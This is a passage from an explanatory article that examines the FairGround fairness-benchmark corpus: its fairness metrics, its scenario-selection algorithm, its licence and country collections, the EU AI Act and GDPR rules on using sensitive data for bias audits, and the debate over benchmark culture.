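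The audit should also cover the fairness measures. FairGround's "equalized odds difference" compares only true positive rates. Suppose a model approves 80 of 100 good borrowers in each of two groups, but 10 of 100 bad borrowers in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. FairGround's measure is 0, which suggests perfect fairness, but the usual equalized odds difference is 0.30, the gap between the false positive rates.

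The outcome that the record lists as favourable determines which errors the measure misses. If the favourable outcome in COMPAS is "not re-arrested", the measure compares how often the model correctly identifies people who are not re-arrested across groups. Differences in this rate were the main complaint in ProPublica's audit. The measure does not count cases where the model predicts that someone will not be re-arrested and they are.

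Two smaller details need checking before anyone repeats the experiment. The paper says it tested single sensitive attributes and pairs of them, but one scenario for the New York police stops combines sex, race and age. The paper also says the after-training method sets group-specific thresholds, but its comparison table lists the method as `CalibratedEqOdds`. In AIF360, the toolkit that supplied the code, `CalibratedEqOdds` is a different technique from the one the paper cites.

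### Which fields predict the results

Simson and colleagues then trained a random forest for each method to predict its delta scores from the computed fields alone. The forests explained a substantial share of the variation. Sensitive AUC helped predict the scores for every method, but the predictions for Adversarial Debiasing were unusual in depending more on the proportions of yes/no and whole-number columns.

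That last result may partly reflect how the files were prepared. FairGround turns each category into its own yes/no column by default, so the original German Credit file and its one-hot version can have different proportions of such columns even though they describe the same loans. Many of the 136 scenarios also share a dataset, so anyone repeating the analysis should keep all scenarios from one family together when splitting them into training and test sets. Otherwise, the forest may learn to recognise Folktables by its size.

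The fields help audit a claimed win. Suppose a new method beats the baseline in 20 of 30 scenarios. If 14 of those wins come from Folktables and the other six from COMPAS, the method has won on only two dataset families, both American. If the wins also cluster where sensitive AUC is low, the method may help only when the other columns poorly predict people's groups.

### How FairGround chooses diverse datasets

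Running every scenario takes a lot of compute, so Simson and colleagues pick smaller sets of scenarios on which the methods behave differently. The invented example below illustrates their algorithm. It gives the Spearman correlation between the methods' delta scores for each pair of scenarios. A1 and A2 come from the same dataset.

| | A1 | A2 | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
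| A2 | 0.8 | – | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | −0.4 | −0.1 | – | −0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | – |
| **Average** | **0.20** | **0.33** | **−0.20** | **0.13** |

1. The algorithm starts with B, which has the lowest average correlation.
2. It adds A1, which has the lowest correlation with B (−0.4). It then removes A2, because each dataset may supply only one scenario.
3. The average correlation of C with B and A1 is (−0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.05. If the rule is to stop when no candidate has an average below 0, the collection is B and A1. If the rule is to collect three scenarios, it adds C.

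With a limit of five scenarios, the algorithm chose two Folktables tasks, Heart Disease, the US mortgage data and the New York police stops. With the cutoff at 0, it chose 22.

"Diverse" refers only to how the seven methods behave. Of the 22 scenarios, 15 (68%) describe the United States, a higher share than in the whole corpus. The five-scenario set may be entirely American, because the 303 rows of Heart Disease almost certainly come from Cleveland. The 22 scenarios also come from only 12 dataset families. The algorithm allows one scenario per dataset but treats variants as separate datasets. Comparing the `base_dataset_name` fields would prevent these repeats.

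The selection also depends on the seven methods. A new kind of method might behave much the same on all 22 scenarios, or differ on ones the algorithm rejected. Because the algorithm selects for disagreement, the results show where methods diverge, not how well they would work for a typical lender or court.

### Collections by licence and country

Simson and colleagues built three more collections from the 32 datasets they count as permissively licensed: all 32, a set of 16 and a set of five. These are the easiest to share, but the licence filter removes COMPAS, the New York police stops and the Chicago police list. The only law datasets left describe communities rather than individuals, so researchers who use these collections can't test a method on data about individual defendants or suspects. The filter also relies on licence labels, which are often unreliable.

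The geographic collections have ten, six and five datasets, in principle one per country. The largest includes American data twice, a synthetic dataset with no country and the drug survey labelled "World", so it covers seven identifiable countries: the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Germany, Portugal, Turkey and Slovenia. Simson and colleagues call this insufficient.

### What the EU AI Act requires

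The EU's AI Act is the main law that could make records like these part of a legal duty. It sets data rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in credit scoring, hiring and policing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed several of these rules and postponed others, so guides from before July 2026 may be out of date.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias (Article 4a) | Already in force |
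| Data governance and documentation (Articles 10 and 11) for uses such as credit, hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| The same, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market by these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

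The duties fall on companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems, and mostly not on researchers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and research done before a product reaches the market. Researchers who test a method on German Credit for a paper have no duties under Article 10, but a lender that trains its scoring model on the same file would.

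The table matches the current text, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, to the fields of a dataset record.

| Article 10 duty | Fields that help | What the record can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Design choices | `typical_col_features`, `processing` | Why the company chose this design |
| Collection, origin and original purpose | Provenance, `description_public`, `purpose_basis`, `years_collected` | – |
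| Annotation, labelling and cleaning | Labelling procedure, RAI annotation fields | The company's own cleaning |
| Assumptions about what the data measure | `typical_col_target`, `target_lvl_good`, `notes_public` | Whether they hold for this product |
| Availability, quantity and suitability | `is_accessible`, `sample_size`, `years_data` | Suitability for this product |
| Examination for bias | Group shares, base rates, missing values by group | Effects on the product's users |
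| Measures against bias | – | Everything |
| Gaps and shortcomings | Question marks, `sensitive_warning` | How to fill the gaps |
| Representative data, as free of errors as possible | Group counts, row-count checks | The population that the product serves |
| Fit with the place and setting of use | `country`, `region`, `intended_context` | The place and setting of use |

Simson and colleagues suggest that FairGround's metadata could be a foundation for this kind of documentation, which is reasonable for origin, labelling and group statistics. But the Act requires data to be assessed against the intended purpose of a particular system, and a dataset record doesn't describe that system. Even a complete record of German Credit would help a lender mainly by showing that borrowers from the 1970s are a poor match for the lender's customers. The documentation that Nayeem and Rafiei audited had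 the same gap, since none of it described target users in a way that could be inspected.

Article 11 requires technical documentation, and the Act's Annex IV lists what it must contain. For data, the list covers provenance, scope, main characteristics, labelling, cleaning, and how the provider obtained and selected the data. The annex also mentions datasheets, and a dataset record could be attached to them. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to provide.

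### Sensitive data in the EU

European data protection law restricts some of the information that a bias audit needs. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies.

| Attribute | Special category? |
|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes |
| Religion, political opinions, trade-union membership | Yes |
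| Health, sex life, sexual orientation | Yes |
| Sex, age | No, but the ordinary GDPR rules apply |
| Foreign-worker status | Not listed, but it may reveal ethnic origin |
| Criminal record | Not in Article 9, but Article 10 of the GDPR restricts it |

A lender therefore needs an Article 9 exception to compare racial groups, but not to compare age groups. Article 4a of the AI Act now provides a legal basis. It replaces Article 10(5), which applied only to suppliers of high-risk systems, and extends the permission to suppliers and users of other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Commission had proposed a weaker test, but the legislators restored the strict one.

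Six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and security measures such as pseudonyms protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
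- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data wouldn't do.

A company can't turn data collected under Article 4a into a public benchmark, because it must delete the data and can't share it. But it can keep the dataset record if the record contains only facts about the dataset and group totals large enough to protect individuals. After the data is deleted, auditors could still use the record to see what the company tested.

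University researchers who only publish or use a benchmark probably can't rely on Article 4a, which covers suppliers and users of AI systems. They need another exception in the GDPR, such as explicit consent or the provision for scientific research. This also applies to old benchmarks such as COMPAS, which contains names, race and criminal histories. The GDPR covers a researcher at an EU university who downloads it, even though the defendants are American. A `legal_basis`* field would record which exception a dataset's creators relied on, but the next user would still have to check whether it applies to them, because their purpose may differ.

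These rules may change again. In October 2026, EU governments announced their negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). One proposed article would confirm that organisations may use personal data to develop AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The amendments are not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. A record that cites a legal rule should therefore include the date when somebody last checked that rule.

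### Does a better corpus entrench benchmark culture?

Some critics object to benchmarks themselves. They argue that fairness depends on who uses a system, on whom and with what power, and that tables of scores lead researchers to treat fairness as a number to improve. A corpus with 136 ready-made scenarios could make that habit worse, because a researcher can now load data about prisoners, patients and schoolchildren with a few lines of code without reading about any of them.

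FairGround takes the objection seriously and warns against a benchmarking culture built on superficial, quantitative ideas of fairness. Its own default shows the risk, because a corpus can spread a bad convention as well as a good one. The default merges people into a majority and a minority, and the full experiment uses these merged groups. Simson, Fabris and Kern had earlier criticised this practice and suspected that benchmarking encourages it, because comparisons are simpler with two groups.

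Researchers were already benchmarking on three flawed datasets before the corpus existed. The results from the 5,440 models are the paper's best evidence against a simple ranking of methods, since no method consistently performs best. A researcher who tests only on Adult can conclude that a method works in general, when testing it on 44 datasets would usually show it failing somewhere.

The adoption of Folktables supports both positions. It was the one clear change among the data practices that Simson, Fabris and Kern checked in 2023 papers, which suggests that researchers will leave a bad dataset when a better one is easy to load. But the replacement is another American survey with an income task, so convenience still decides which people fairness research studies. The absence of religion from all 36 older datasets also shows this, and adding more existing data won't fill that gap.

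How people report their results probably matters more than the size of the corpus. A single average over 136 scenarios would combine loan defaults, arrests and heart disease, and give about a third of its weight to whichever family has the most files and attributes. It is better to choose scenarios whose records match the claim, report each one separately with its groups unmerged where the counts allow, and list the scenarios where the method made things worse. If only two datasets match a claim about lending, the paper should rest on those two, and its authors should acknowledge how little evidence that is.
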